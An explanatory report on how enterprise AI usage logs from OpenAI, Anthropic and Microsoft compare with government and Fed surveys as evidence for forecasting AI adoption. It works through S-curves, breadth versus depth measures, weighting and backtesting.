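# Using enterprise usage telemetry to forecast the pace of AI diffusion

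## What usage logs record and what a diffusion forecast predicts

In economics, diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms and workers over time, along with its increasing use by those who already have it. Forecasts of how fast AI will diffuse inform budgets, training policy and the financing of data centres. Most of the evidence for these forecasts has come from surveys, in which statistical offices or research teams ask firms or workers whether they use AI. AI suppliers have another kind of evidence, because businesses mostly use generative AI as a rented service and each employee request leaves a record on the supplier's system. These records are called usage logs, or telemetry.

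A supplier can count every message its business customers send, and can do so the same day, so it can track the spread of AI sooner than a survey could, at least among those customers. Whether its logs also measure that spread better than a survey depends on what they contain and what the forecaster wants to predict. Forecasters use "diffusion" to mean at least three different quantities.

### What the logs contain

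Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that a company buys and administers for its staff. Their basic table has one row for each organisation in each week, starting with the week it adopted the product, and records the number of messages, active users and output tokens. Suppliers measure the text a model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. If a customer keeps its workspace open but nobody logs in, the table records zero use for that week; otherwise dormant customers would drop out and average use would look higher than it was. The researchers count weeks from each customer's adoption date, so they can compare firms that joined in 2024 and 2026 after the same number of weeks. They also group firms that joined in the same quarter into a cohort and follow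 it over time.

An automated classifier assigns each message to one of 60 kinds of task, and job titles from the customers' administrative records show whether the sender is, for example, an analyst or an executive. No researcher read individual messages. Adding this detail reduces coverage. The job-title analysis covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, and the task analysis covers only 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages.

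Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to sample seven days of conversations for each of its reports. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), it sampled conversations every day, in enough detail to show how use changed by the hour, which no survey of firms can do. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

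The ChatGPT Enterprise data leave out personal accounts, in-house tools that firms build on OpenAI's models, and AI products that firms buy from OpenAI's competitors. They include the number of analysts who used the product but not the number employed, so the share of analysts who use it is unknown. They also don't record what employees did with the answers or whether the firm sold more as a result.

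### Breadth, depth and the productivity effect

Breadth, which economists call the extensive margin, is how many firms or workers use the technology at all. Depth, the intensive margin, is how much they use it and for how many tasks. The productivity effect is how much the technology changes what a firm or an economy gets out of its inputs. A forecast that AI will spread quickly can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

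Even breadth depends on what one counts. Suppose one firm has 910 workers, nine others have ten each, and only the large one uses AI. The firm-weighted rate, which counts each firm equally, is 10%. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm by its number of workers, is 91%, even if only a handful of the 910 ever use the product. Published figures differ for similar reasons. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, cites three US surveys that put use at 18% of firms, 41% of workers and 78% of the labour force.

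*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a fortnightly survey of firms by the US Census Bureau, to measure separately whether a firm uses AI, how many of its business functions use it, and how many tasks its workers use it for. Workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and some firms adopt it without any of their workers using it in their own tasks.

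Depth is harder to measure. In January, a hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees pays for 200 seats (accounts that staff may use). In a typical week, 120 people use their seats, sending 20 messages each and getting 500-token answers. By December the firm has 600 seats, but only 180 people use theirs in a week, and they send 15 messages each. Twenty of the 180 are engineers who now send their messages to an agent, a program that works through a task on its own, and each of those messages uses 50,000 tokens. Everyone else still gets 500-token answers.

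| Measure | January | December | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seats | 200 | 600 | 3 times |
| Weekly users | 120 | 180 | 1.5 times |
| Messages per week | 2,400 | 2,700 | 1.1 times |
| Output tokens per week | 1.2 million | 16.2 million | 13.5 times |

A forecaster measuring the growth of AI use at this firm could choose from four rates, and dividing by users does not settle which to use. Messages per user fell by a quarter, while average weekly tokens per user rose ninefold, from 10,000 to 90,000. That average rose because twenty engineers account for 93% of December's tokens. The typical user, who is not an engineer, went from 10,000 tokens a week to 7,500. A survey asking whether the firm uses AI would have recorded "yes" in both months and shown no change. The table does not show whether the firm produces more.

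Measures taken from real logs also grow at very different rates. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that over about a year, ChatGPT Enterprise seats grew roughly ninefold, weekly messages eightfold, messages from the average worker by 30%, and reasoning tokens per organisation through the API 320-fold. The API lets a customer's own software call a model. Messages per seat fell, because seats grew faster than messages. The 30% rise must therefore be calculated per something other than seats, presumably per active user.

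Agents make message counts a worse measure of how deeply people use AI, because one instruction can now start hours of work. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, took a single human prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* attributes only 36% of the gap between the heaviest-using firms and typical ones to message volume, and the rest to each interaction doing more.

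Chatterji and colleagues say no single number captures depth, so they use four measures: messages per employee in weeks when the firm is active, weekly users per employee, output tokens per employee, and messages per weekly user. The choice of measure changes which industries appear to lead. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026), manufacturing ranks sixth of eight industries for ChatGPT adoption but first for intensity of use. The report describes tokens as a useful proxy for depth but an imperfect measure of business value, because a short answer can be worth much more than a long one.

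The productivity effect has two common measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, including labour, equipment and software. Suppose a firm buys AI and then produces 4% more in the same hours, while the AI adds 3% to its combined inputs. Its labour productivity has risen by 4%, but its total factor productivity has risen by only about 1%. Because the two measures can differ by a large factor, a forecast of "AI's productivity gain" is ambiguous unless it names the measure.

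Usage may run well ahead of both. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, which most industries use and whose gains depend on further inventions and reorganisation by its users. Interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) fit that description, as people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This evidence is weak because one supplier's customers are describing their own successes, but if they are right, token counts should climb for some time before output does. Heavy use among prosperous firms also doesn't show that AI made them prosperous. As Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) pointed out about OpenAI's figures, the heaviest users may simply have the most to spend.

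### The S-curve

To forecast breadth, one needs some shape for the path from few users to many. The usual choice is the S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then flattens. The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, gave the approach its classic form. He fitted curves to the use of hybrid seed corn in different parts of the United States, with the logistic function, which Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, writes as:

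Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here Q(t) is the share of firms, farms or workers using the technology at time t, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. L is the ceiling at which the curve flattens, and k sets how fast use spreads. The curve reaches half its ceiling at date t₀, when it is also steepest. Q grows at the proportional rate k(1 − Q/L). Early on, Q is tiny beside L, so the term in brackets is close to one and use grows almost exponentially at rate k. Later, fewer potential users are left to adopt, so the term shrinks towards zero and growth slows.

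The formula has no starting date because a logistic curve never reaches zero. Griliches used the date of 10% penetration as the start, as Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2018) summarises it. If that means a tenth of the ceiling, the start falls 2.2/k years before the midpoint, where 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9. For example, a technology with a ceiling of 60% of firms, a speed of 0.8 a year and a midpoint in year 6 starts at year 3.25. It reaches 10% of firms in year 4, 30% in year 6 and 50% in year 8. It takes five and a half years to climb from a tenth to nine tenths of its ceiling, and doubling the speed would halve that time.

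The starting date, speed and ceiling together determine the whole forecast. A supplier with weekly data can help most in estimating the speed and least in estimating the ceiling, which is hard to infer from the early part of a curve.

The formula describes a path but does not explain it. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities and warns against treating cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. The warning applies to AI logs because their measures can grow differently. The share of firms using AI cannot pass 100%, so it must eventually level off. Tokens per week have no such limit, and one firm's agents can multiply them without adding a user, so there is no particular reason to expect a curve that fits the share to fit the tokens.

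Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with his logistic curve's treatment of time as essentially exogenous, so that adoption rises simply because time passes. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a version in which adoption depended directly on profitability.

### Four kinds of evidence, and what counts as an improvement

Usage logs and representative surveys are two of the four kinds of evidence that can feed these forecasts. Usage logs record what one supplier's customers do with its products each week. They measure depth of use directly, but only within those products, and they measure breadth only as the number of customers the supplier has. Representative surveys question a sample of firms or workers that mirrors the whole economy, including non-users. They measure breadth directly, from respondents' reports, but depth only roughly.

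Task exposure scores rate how far AI could in principle do or speed up the tasks of a job. They don't measure breadth, depth or productivity, but they can predict use. In *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), national exposure alone accounts for 77% of the variation in Claude use between countries. Historical data on technologies such as electricity, computers and the internet measure all three quantities directly, from the first users to saturation and into the productivity statistics, but they don't cover AI.

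None of the four therefore directly measures AI's own effect on productivity, unless one counts managers' estimates in surveys. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own data, writing that usage data "only carries so much information" and that Claude's impact will ultimately be visible in aggregates such as employment and productivity as much as in its logs.

Usage logs improve a forecast if adding them reduces its out-of-sample error, which is the gap between the forecast and outcomes that weren't used to build it. A backtest measures this without waiting years for new outcomes. The forecaster picks a past date, uses only the data available then to make two forecasts that are identical except that one includes the logs, and scores both against what followed. The forecaster then repeats this from other dates. Suppose that, from four dates, the forecast without logs missed the share of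 firms using AI six months later by 2, 1, 3 and 2 percentage points, and the forecast with logs missed by 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 1. The average miss falls from 2 points to 1.5, so the logs helped overall, although they made the second forecast worse.

A close fit to past data would not show that a model can forecast. Adding data nearly always improves the fit, but some of what the model fits is noise, which is why, as Wagenvoort notes, simpler models often predict better. Researchers on other technologies already backtest their models, checking forecasts against data the models were not fitted to. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) backtests its preferred curve on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that it beats the popular alternatives. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026)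 also uses backtesting, and finds that new measures of growth do better than year-on-year trends and fitted S-curves.

The result of such a test depends heavily on which forecast the logs are compared with. Beating a straight line through old survey results is too easy, because BTOS already records how many firms expect to be using AI in six months. The logs must improve on a forecast that uses those stated plans. The outcome must also be measured outside the logs, because a supplier can predict its token sales very well from past sales without knowing how many firms in the economy use AI or how their output per hour changes. Each quantity needs its own score, since logs that reduce the error on depth may not reduce it on breadth.

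## The case for forecasting from usage logs

The strongest argument for usage logs is that they record details that surveys have trouble collecting. A manager answering the Census Bureau's questions has to know what the staff did with AI over the past two weeks. A firm where one person tried a chatbot once gives the same "yes" as a firm whose accounts department relies on one. Logs record and count uses as they happen, and show what people asked AI to do. If AI's effect on the economy comes mostly from firms using it more heavily and for more kinds of work, then data that track those changes should forecast the effect best.

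Economists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have built the case for forecasting AI diffusion from usage logs since 2025. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that surveys cover more of the economy and can be used to find out why some firms don't use AI, but they consider self-reports less detailed than logs and prone to faulty recall. These economists' main studies of business customers do not compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the logs, so the claim that better measurement improves forecasts is still an inference.

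The clearest advantage of usage logs is speed, but for now it mostly benefits the suppliers. Everyone else has to wait for publication. Chatterji and colleagues published their paper in August 2026 with data ending in March, and Microsoft published a series in May 2026 that ended in September 2025. Anthropic was faster, publishing its February 2026 sample after about six weeks. The Census Bureau, by comparison, surveys firms every two weeks.

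### From a message to a data series

Suppose an analyst at a bank asks ChatGPT Enterprise which branches had the most late loan payments last quarter. OpenAI's system stores the employer's account, the user, the time and the length of the answer. These four fields are enough to fill in the table of usage by organisation and week. The request adds one message, a few hundred tokens and, if it is the analyst's first that week, one active user.

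One automated classifier then labels the task, here probably "data analysis". Another, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5 mini, uses only the job title to assign an occupation and a rank and to guess whether the person manages anyone. Titles such as "project manager" need a separate label because their holders may manage nobody. Chatterji and colleagues also have each title only as of a single date, so someone promoted in January appears to have held the new job all along.

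To turn labelled messages into a figure for all customers, the researchers have to choose weights. Pooling every user lets the largest customers dominate, while averaging across firms gives a firm with 50 users the same weight as one with 50,000. The researchers publish both figures for the mix of occupations and ranks among users.

Other suppliers classify their data differently. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 5.5 million sessions with the chat version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. To learn what users intended, they classified one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation, with three others as context, because a prompt like "give me 10 more" is unclear on its own. To learn what work was involved, they matched whole conversations to O*NET, the US Labor Department's database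 of what each occupation does. A conversation that fits three work activities counts a third towards each.

Anthropic also uses O*NET. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) counts each prompt and its reply as one unit for customers who call Claude from their own software, even when the pair comes from the middle of a longer exchange. A tenth of usage therefore means something different at each supplier, and the three series cannot be added together. A change of classifier can also break a single supplier's series. When Anthropic switched to a newer Claude model as its classifier, the new model labelled 49% of a set of conversations as automated, while the old one labelled 45% of the same set.

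Privacy rules then exclude small counts. Microsoft releases only aggregates that cover at least five users from five customers. Appel and colleagues required at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts to report a country, or a task within a country. For request categories that their system derives from the conversations, they required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

These thresholds are a bigger problem for forecasters than for most readers. A use of AI that has only just reached an industry has few users, so the thresholds exclude it when it would be most useful to see. Counts and colleagues also dropped any activity below 0.05% of the total, in their case to avoid false detections, which left 169 of the 332 activities at the O*NET level they used.

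### New customers and old ones

The best example of what this machinery can deliver is a split of growth into two parts. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Chatterji and colleagues found, the output tokens of ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew about sevenfold. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, they grew nearly fourfold. If one sets the June 2025 total at 1, the arithmetic is short:

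| Customers | June 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joined by June 2025 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Joined later | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Existing customers supplied slightly less than half of the growth. A yes-or-no survey of AI use would have missed all of their contribution.

The split helps forecasting because the two sources of growth can slow at different times. Sevenfold growth in nine months is about 24% a month, and fourfold is about 17%. If OpenAI ran short of large firms to sign up, total growth would slow, and a forecaster with only the total might conclude that firms had lost interest. A forecaster with cohort data would see that existing customers were still increasing their use at the old rate.

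The one-half figure depends on the date used to separate new customers from existing ones. If a firm joined in July 2025 and then tripled its use, all of its use counts as new, so the figure probably understates how much growth came from firms using the product more after they joined. The token total also doesn't show whether existing customers' use grew because more of their employees logged in or because the same employees did more.

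Use accelerated in all the cohorts at once in early 2026, regardless of when they had joined. If use depended only on how long a firm had had the product, each cohort would have accelerated at a different time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the acceleration to developments that affected customers broadly, but don't name them. The logs recorded the change as it happened, but they would not have helped anyone predict it. A forecaster who assumed in December that each cohort would follow the path of the one before would have forecast too little use.

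### Which firms adopt, and which use it most

Chatterji and colleagues also used a language model to help match customer accounts to the published financial statements of US public companies. In 2024 the median adopter was much larger than the median non-adopter, with 2,934 workers and $2.28 billion in revenue against 424 workers and $210 million. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt in a given year, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. Both gaps were slightly larger when the researchers compared companies only with others in their own industry.

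Adopters differed from other firms in more than size. They already had higher revenue per employee and had invested more in research, software and administration. Firms with a lot of plant and equipment per worker were generally less likely to adopt than otherwise similar ones. Forecasters can use these traits, with some caution, to predict which firms will adopt next. Of the three kinds of investment, administrative spending had the strongest link with adoption, but that link halves and loses statistical significance when the researchers exclude technology and research-heavy industries. The comparison group may also include firms that use another supplier's AI.

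Among the adopters, the pattern by size reverses. Larger firms sent fewer messages, had fewer weekly users and generated fewer tokens per employee.

The results for revenue per employee are weaker. When the researchers plotted the distributions, firms with heavy token use per employee had higher revenue per employee than light users or non-adopters. But in regressions that held assets, equipment, size and industry constant, revenue per employee had no statistically significant relation with any of the four measures of intensity. The estimate for messages per employee was 0.062 with a standard error of 0.044, so the true figure could easily be zero, and the researchers found no meaningful association for tokens per employee or messages per user.

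Chatterji and colleagues nevertheless write later in the paper that more productive adopters "tend to use ChatGPT Enterprise more broadly per employee", a stronger claim than these estimates support. The regressions also predict this year's use from last year's revenue, so they test whether productive firms use AI more but can't show whether using it makes firms productive.

### Who uses it, and for what

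Job titles let the researchers study differences in use within a firm, which surveys of firms barely capture. Six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users at the average firm, and early-career workers made up 7%. Early-career users sent by far the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average active user at the same firm. Analysts and marketing staff were also above average.

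*From assistance to execution* (OpenAI, 2026) presents its finding that trainees send more messages per user than leaders as a correction to surveys, many of which have found more AI use among leaders. Both can be true. Suppose 90% of a firm's executives use ChatGPT and send five messages a week each, while 30% of its trainees use it and send fifteen. Executives would rank first in a survey of who uses ChatGPT, and trainees would rank first in the logs for messages per user. Since OpenAI doesn't know how many trainees its customers employ, its logs can't show which group has the higher share of users. They do show how many messages each group's users send, which a survey could measure only by asking people to count their own.

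The task labels also distinguish how many people use AI for a task from how much they use it for that task. More than half of weekly users wrote documents or technical text with ChatGPT Enterprise. Many people also asked for overviews of a topic or asked legal questions, but these requests made up few messages. Industries differed in what their workers tried (finance staff asked far more about tax and finance), but in every industry most messages went to a similar set of tasks. If this pattern holds, a firm's industry is a better predictor of which uses it will try than of where most of its usage will go.

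Anthropic's data on its API cover a kind of use that employees may not notice. Appel and colleagues classified a million API records from August 2025, from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic. Of these records, 44% involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs, and about 10% involved office and administrative work. The least-used 80% of task categories accounted for 10.5% of use. In 77% of the records, the customer had handed Claude a task to complete with little or no collaboration, which Anthropic calls automation. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, automation made up about half of use.

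Data this detailed can start to explain why firms automate some tasks and not others. Price seems to matter little. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. Information may matter more. API customers pay for every token they send, so they have reason to supply only what a task needs, and the tasks with long answers needed much longer inputs. Tasks with twice the input had answers only about 30% longer. Appel and colleagues infer that firms whose knowledge is in scattered files and people's heads will be slower to use AI for complex work. Both estimates compare different tasks in a single month, and the researchers call the price estimate preliminary. It is a weak basis for predicting how use will change as prices fall over several years.

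*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the ten most common tasks rose from 28% of API records in August 2025 to 32% in November, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) puts them at 33% in February. Coding also shifted from chat to the API. Between August and February, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, where the coding agent Claude Code had come to supply much of the traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, each with its own task label, so one programming job can be recorded as many kinds of work. The automated share of API use fell sharply over the same months, so forecasts should not treat the 77% measured in August 2025 as a constant.

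A forecaster who watched only the chat product would have concluded that coding's share of AI use was falling. Microsoft's logs could mislead forecasters in a similar way. Programming's share of Copilot Chat use fell in the summer of 2025. Counts and colleagues suspect that programmers had moved to tools inside their coding software, such as GitHub Copilot, though they say this needs confirming.

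Counts and colleagues' larger finding is that people use Copilot Chat as a general office assistant. They estimate that 82% to 89% of its use is for work. Looking things up and polishing text account for almost 60% of prompts. Over 114 days in 2025, the share of prompts that sought information fell from 38% to 33%, while the share that refined existing text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. The researchers suggest that people are moving away from treating the assistant as a search engine, but note that the period is short. The number of searches may still have risen throughout the period, because these figures are shares of all prompts.

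They also compare Copilot use with the work Americans do. Handling objects and general physical activity make up 23% of all work but almost none of the use, while getting information and making decisions make up 6% of the work and more than a quarter of the use. Even in consulting, activities that account for an estimated 47% of the work do not appear in the Copilot data, and in manufacturing the figure is 57%.

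Counts and colleagues expect use to grow in the underused activities because they assume the mix of Copilot use will move towards the mix of work people do. This is the closest the paper comes to a forecast, and nothing in the logs tests the assumption. Editing makes up over a fifth of what users bring to Copilot, although few jobs include it as an official duty, and there is no obvious reason for that share to shrink. The paper also gives no time series for total use, so a forecaster can learn from it what people do with Copilot but cannot fit a growth curve.

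### Which unit to forecast

The growth rates that OpenAI reported for the year to late 2025 show how much depends on the unit. The eightfold rise in messages means doubling every four months, the 30% rise in messages per worker means doubling every two and a half years or so, and the 320-fold rise in reasoning tokens per organisation means doubling every six weeks. (Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers.)

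The 30% rise in messages per worker could be accurately quoted as evidence of gradual adoption, and the 320-fold rise as evidence of an explosion. Total messages grew eightfold while messages per worker grew only 1.3-fold, which implies that about six times as many workers were sending them, so most of this growth came from more workers using AI. The 320-fold rise started from a very low base because OpenAI had released its first reasoning models only in late 2024. Another year at that rate would make a rise of about 100,000-fold in two years.

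Agents have since made the choice harder. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. For the 28 days to 11 June, the researchers compared Codex's share of users with its share of the output tokens people generated on ChatGPT and Codex together.

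| Accounts | Share of users who used Codex | Codex share of output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The same gap shows up within a single occupation. The average engineer at a customer organisation generated 26.8% of their tokens on Codex, yet Codex produced 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens. Suppose three engineers use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each, while a fourth uses only Codex and generates 270,000. The average engineer's Codex share is then 25%, but Codex's share of the total is 90%. The average share is the number needed to forecast how many engineers will work with agents, while the share of the total is needed to forecast demand for computing power.

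The change was also quick. Chatterji and colleagues describe enterprise token output as overwhelmingly non-agentic in data that run to March 2026, and less than three months later Codex supplied most of the tokens at organisations. Johnston and colleagues also include the cheaper Business plan in their sample, but that is unlikely to explain much of the change. A token forecast made in March and based on chat use would have assumed a product mix that would soon be out of date. Weekly data would have revealed the error within weeks, which is a good reason to have them.

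Message counts measure agent use poorly, so Johnston and colleagues suggest tracking how hard the delegated tasks are, how long agents run, and how many a person runs at once. For a sample of individual accounts, they had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Part of this rise may come from users sending more requests, since a user who sends more in a month is more likely to send at least one that long.

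The closest thing to a forecast in their paper is its use of OpenAI as a preview of customer organisations. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI's engineers already did most of their AI work through agents while its other departments lagged, much the same pattern as in customer organisations in mid-2026. OpenAI's other departments then caught up, with Codex's share of tokens in functions such as legal and recruiting rising from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. If customers follow the same path, agent use in their legal and sales teams is about to jump.

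Some of OpenAI's numbers fit that. Weekly Codex users in customers' legal teams have grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. But the base was so small that Codex still produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens in June. OpenAI's own staff also have unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who build the tool. Johnston and colleagues call the company unrepresentative and present its experience as a picture of AI use once the obstacles are gone. The harder part of the forecast is when those obstacles will disappear at other firms, and OpenAI's history provides no evidence on that.

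A second kind of preview comes from comparing customers with one another. Each month OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user, and calls the top tenth "frontier" firms and those around the middle "typical". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June.

This gap supports two different forecasts. If frontier firms are early adopters, typical firms will come to use AI as much as frontier firms do now, and average use has a long way to climb. If frontier firms are different, with more programmers or more to spend, the gap could last for years and average use might level off much sooner. Following the same firms from month to month could help distinguish these cases. But OpenAI recalculates the top tenth every month, so a widening gap does not show that the January leaders pulled further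 ahead.

Comparing with the previous year does not help either, because OpenAI's 2025 report used a different unit and a different cut-off, the 95th percentile. It found that frontier firms sent about twice as many messages per seat as the median firm.

### Who produces the figures

Everyone who wrote these studies works for, or was paid by, the company whose product they measure. Aaron Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist. David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton worked on both OpenAI papers as paid contractors, which both papers disclose. Anthropic's staff write its reports. The Copilot study has twelve authors, all at Microsoft.

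Nothing here suggests that the numbers are wrong, and several results are unflattering, such as the lack of a link with revenue per employee. Commercial interest probably affects which figures reach the headline more than it affects the figures themselves. OpenAI's announcement of the 8.3-fold gap also advises executives on how to close it and invites Enterprise customers to request a benchmark of their company against the leaders.

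Chatterji and colleagues write that rapid adoption should not be equated with an immediate transformation of productivity, and they want future work to connect logs to output and to changes in how firms are organised. Where suppliers report benefits, these are mostly workers' own estimates of time saved. Anthropic has come closest to an actual forecast. It estimated how long use per head would take to even out across US states, and had to lengthen that estimate within ten weeks.

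Outsiders can do little of this work themselves. Anthropic publishes task-level data with its reports, so other researchers can at least re-analyse the aggregates. OpenAI releases less. Chatterji and colleagues used a random sample of the public companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information, and they report token growth only as an index that starts at 1. Outside forecasters can see that use rose sevenfold, but not how many tokens or firms it started from.

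## The case for forecasting from representative surveys

Statistical agencies have a count of all the firms in the economy, which OpenAI's token index lacks. The US Census Bureau keeps a register of the country's businesses, so when it draws a sample it knows how many firms each answer represents. If 180 of 1,000 sampled firms use AI, then about 18% of all firms do, give or take two percentage points. A supplier can't estimate that share from its customer count alone.

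Forecasters need to know the total number of potential users because growth along an S-curve slows as that pool runs out. Suppose a supplier's customers double in a year, from 50,000 firms to 100,000. If a million firms could eventually use the product, most of the growth is still to come, but if only 120,000 could, growth is nearly over. The supplier's logs would show the same doubling in either case.

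The firms that will adopt next year are also missing from the logs, since they aren't customers yet. A survey can reach them and collect their plans. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Ron Jarmin (2026) concludes from an earlier Census Bureau survey of management practices that businesses can answer qualitative questions and that their answers about the future add useful context.

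A survey can also ask firms why they don't use AI. The AI supplement to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lets firms with no plans to use AI select their reasons, such as finding it too expensive, not knowing what it can do, having been disappointed by earlier use, or thinking it doesn't apply to their business. These reasons are evidence about the ceiling of the adoption curve, which is hard to estimate from early usage data. Firms that find AI too expensive may adopt it when the price falls, while firms that have no use for it may never adopt it. But the answers are opinions, and a roofing contractor who sees no use for AI today may see one next year.

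### How the three main surveys work

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is the largest of these surveys. Each year, according to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses, taking the same percentage from each industry in each state. It divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks. The survey covers most nonfarm businesses with employees, but not self-employed people without staff.

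The Bureau asks each business whether it used AI in any of its functions during a particular two weeks, and whether it expects to use AI during the next six months. Respondents can answer yes, no or "do not know". Firms don't have to take part, and about 20,000 answered each survey in late 2025. The Bureau gives their answers more weight to make up for the firms that didn't reply, first within each state and size group and then within each industry and size group.

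The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of workers that has run since 2020 and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024. A typical round gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses. Its main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Nobody can be asked about thousands of possible tasks, so since August 2025 the survey has asked each worker about the ten most important tasks in their occupation (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do*).

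In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta used its monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty to ask executives whether their firms used any of seven kinds of technology, from large language models to robots and autonomous vehicles. It received 1,032 responses.

### Why they gave 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen (2026) compared the three results for late 2025 in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board.

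| Survey | Who answers | What the rate measures | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BTOS | One respondent per firm | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses any of the seven technologies | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the difference comes from whom each survey samples and what it counts. Firm size matters a great deal because 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. To illustrate the effect with Allen's firm-size figures, suppose adoption rises from 15% in the smallest class to 60% in the largest.

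| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Assumed adoption | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 15% | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 35% | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 60% | 0.5 | 33.7 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 16 | 43 |

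Each entry in the last two columns is the class's share multiplied by its adoption rate. The same firms, using AI in the same way, have an overall adoption rate of 16% or 43% depending on the weights. If adoption in the largest class rose from 60% to 70%, the employment-weighted rate would rise by 5.6 points and the firm-weighted rate by only 0.1. A forecaster who follows only the firm-weighted rate could miss a large shift among the biggest employers.

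Weighting explains less of the real gap than this example might suggest. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate for that winter was 32%, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The rate in the Atlanta Fed's sample was 69.4% even when each firm counted equally.

John Haltiwanger, an economist who advises the Census Bureau on measuring AI, attributes much of the rest to differences in which firms are surveyed. In the Richmond Fed interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he said that small surveys of executives lean towards larger firms and industries that use a lot of AI. When his team selected BTOS firms with a similar mix of sizes and industries, it got rates of 50% to 70%. If that is the reason, 78% is a fair estimate for the kind of firm in the Atlanta sample but too high for the economy as a whole.

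Adoption rates also depend on what the survey asks. A firm that uses machine learning to process data, or has a robot in its warehouse, counts as a user in the Atlanta survey even if nobody there has used a chatbot. Counting only firms that use large language models lowers the rate from 78% to 54%. This is still above the 41% of workers who use generative AI themselves, as expected, since every employee of an adopting firm counts towards the 54%.

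Allen recommends BTOS for the share of businesses that use AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers, and the Atlanta survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work. A forecaster should pick one of these surveys and score the forecast against it.

### Functions, tasks and jobs

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added a long set of AI questions to BTOS and asked all 1.2 million firms in the survey to answer them. About 117,000 replied. Bonney and colleagues analysed the answers, which covered 15 business functions.

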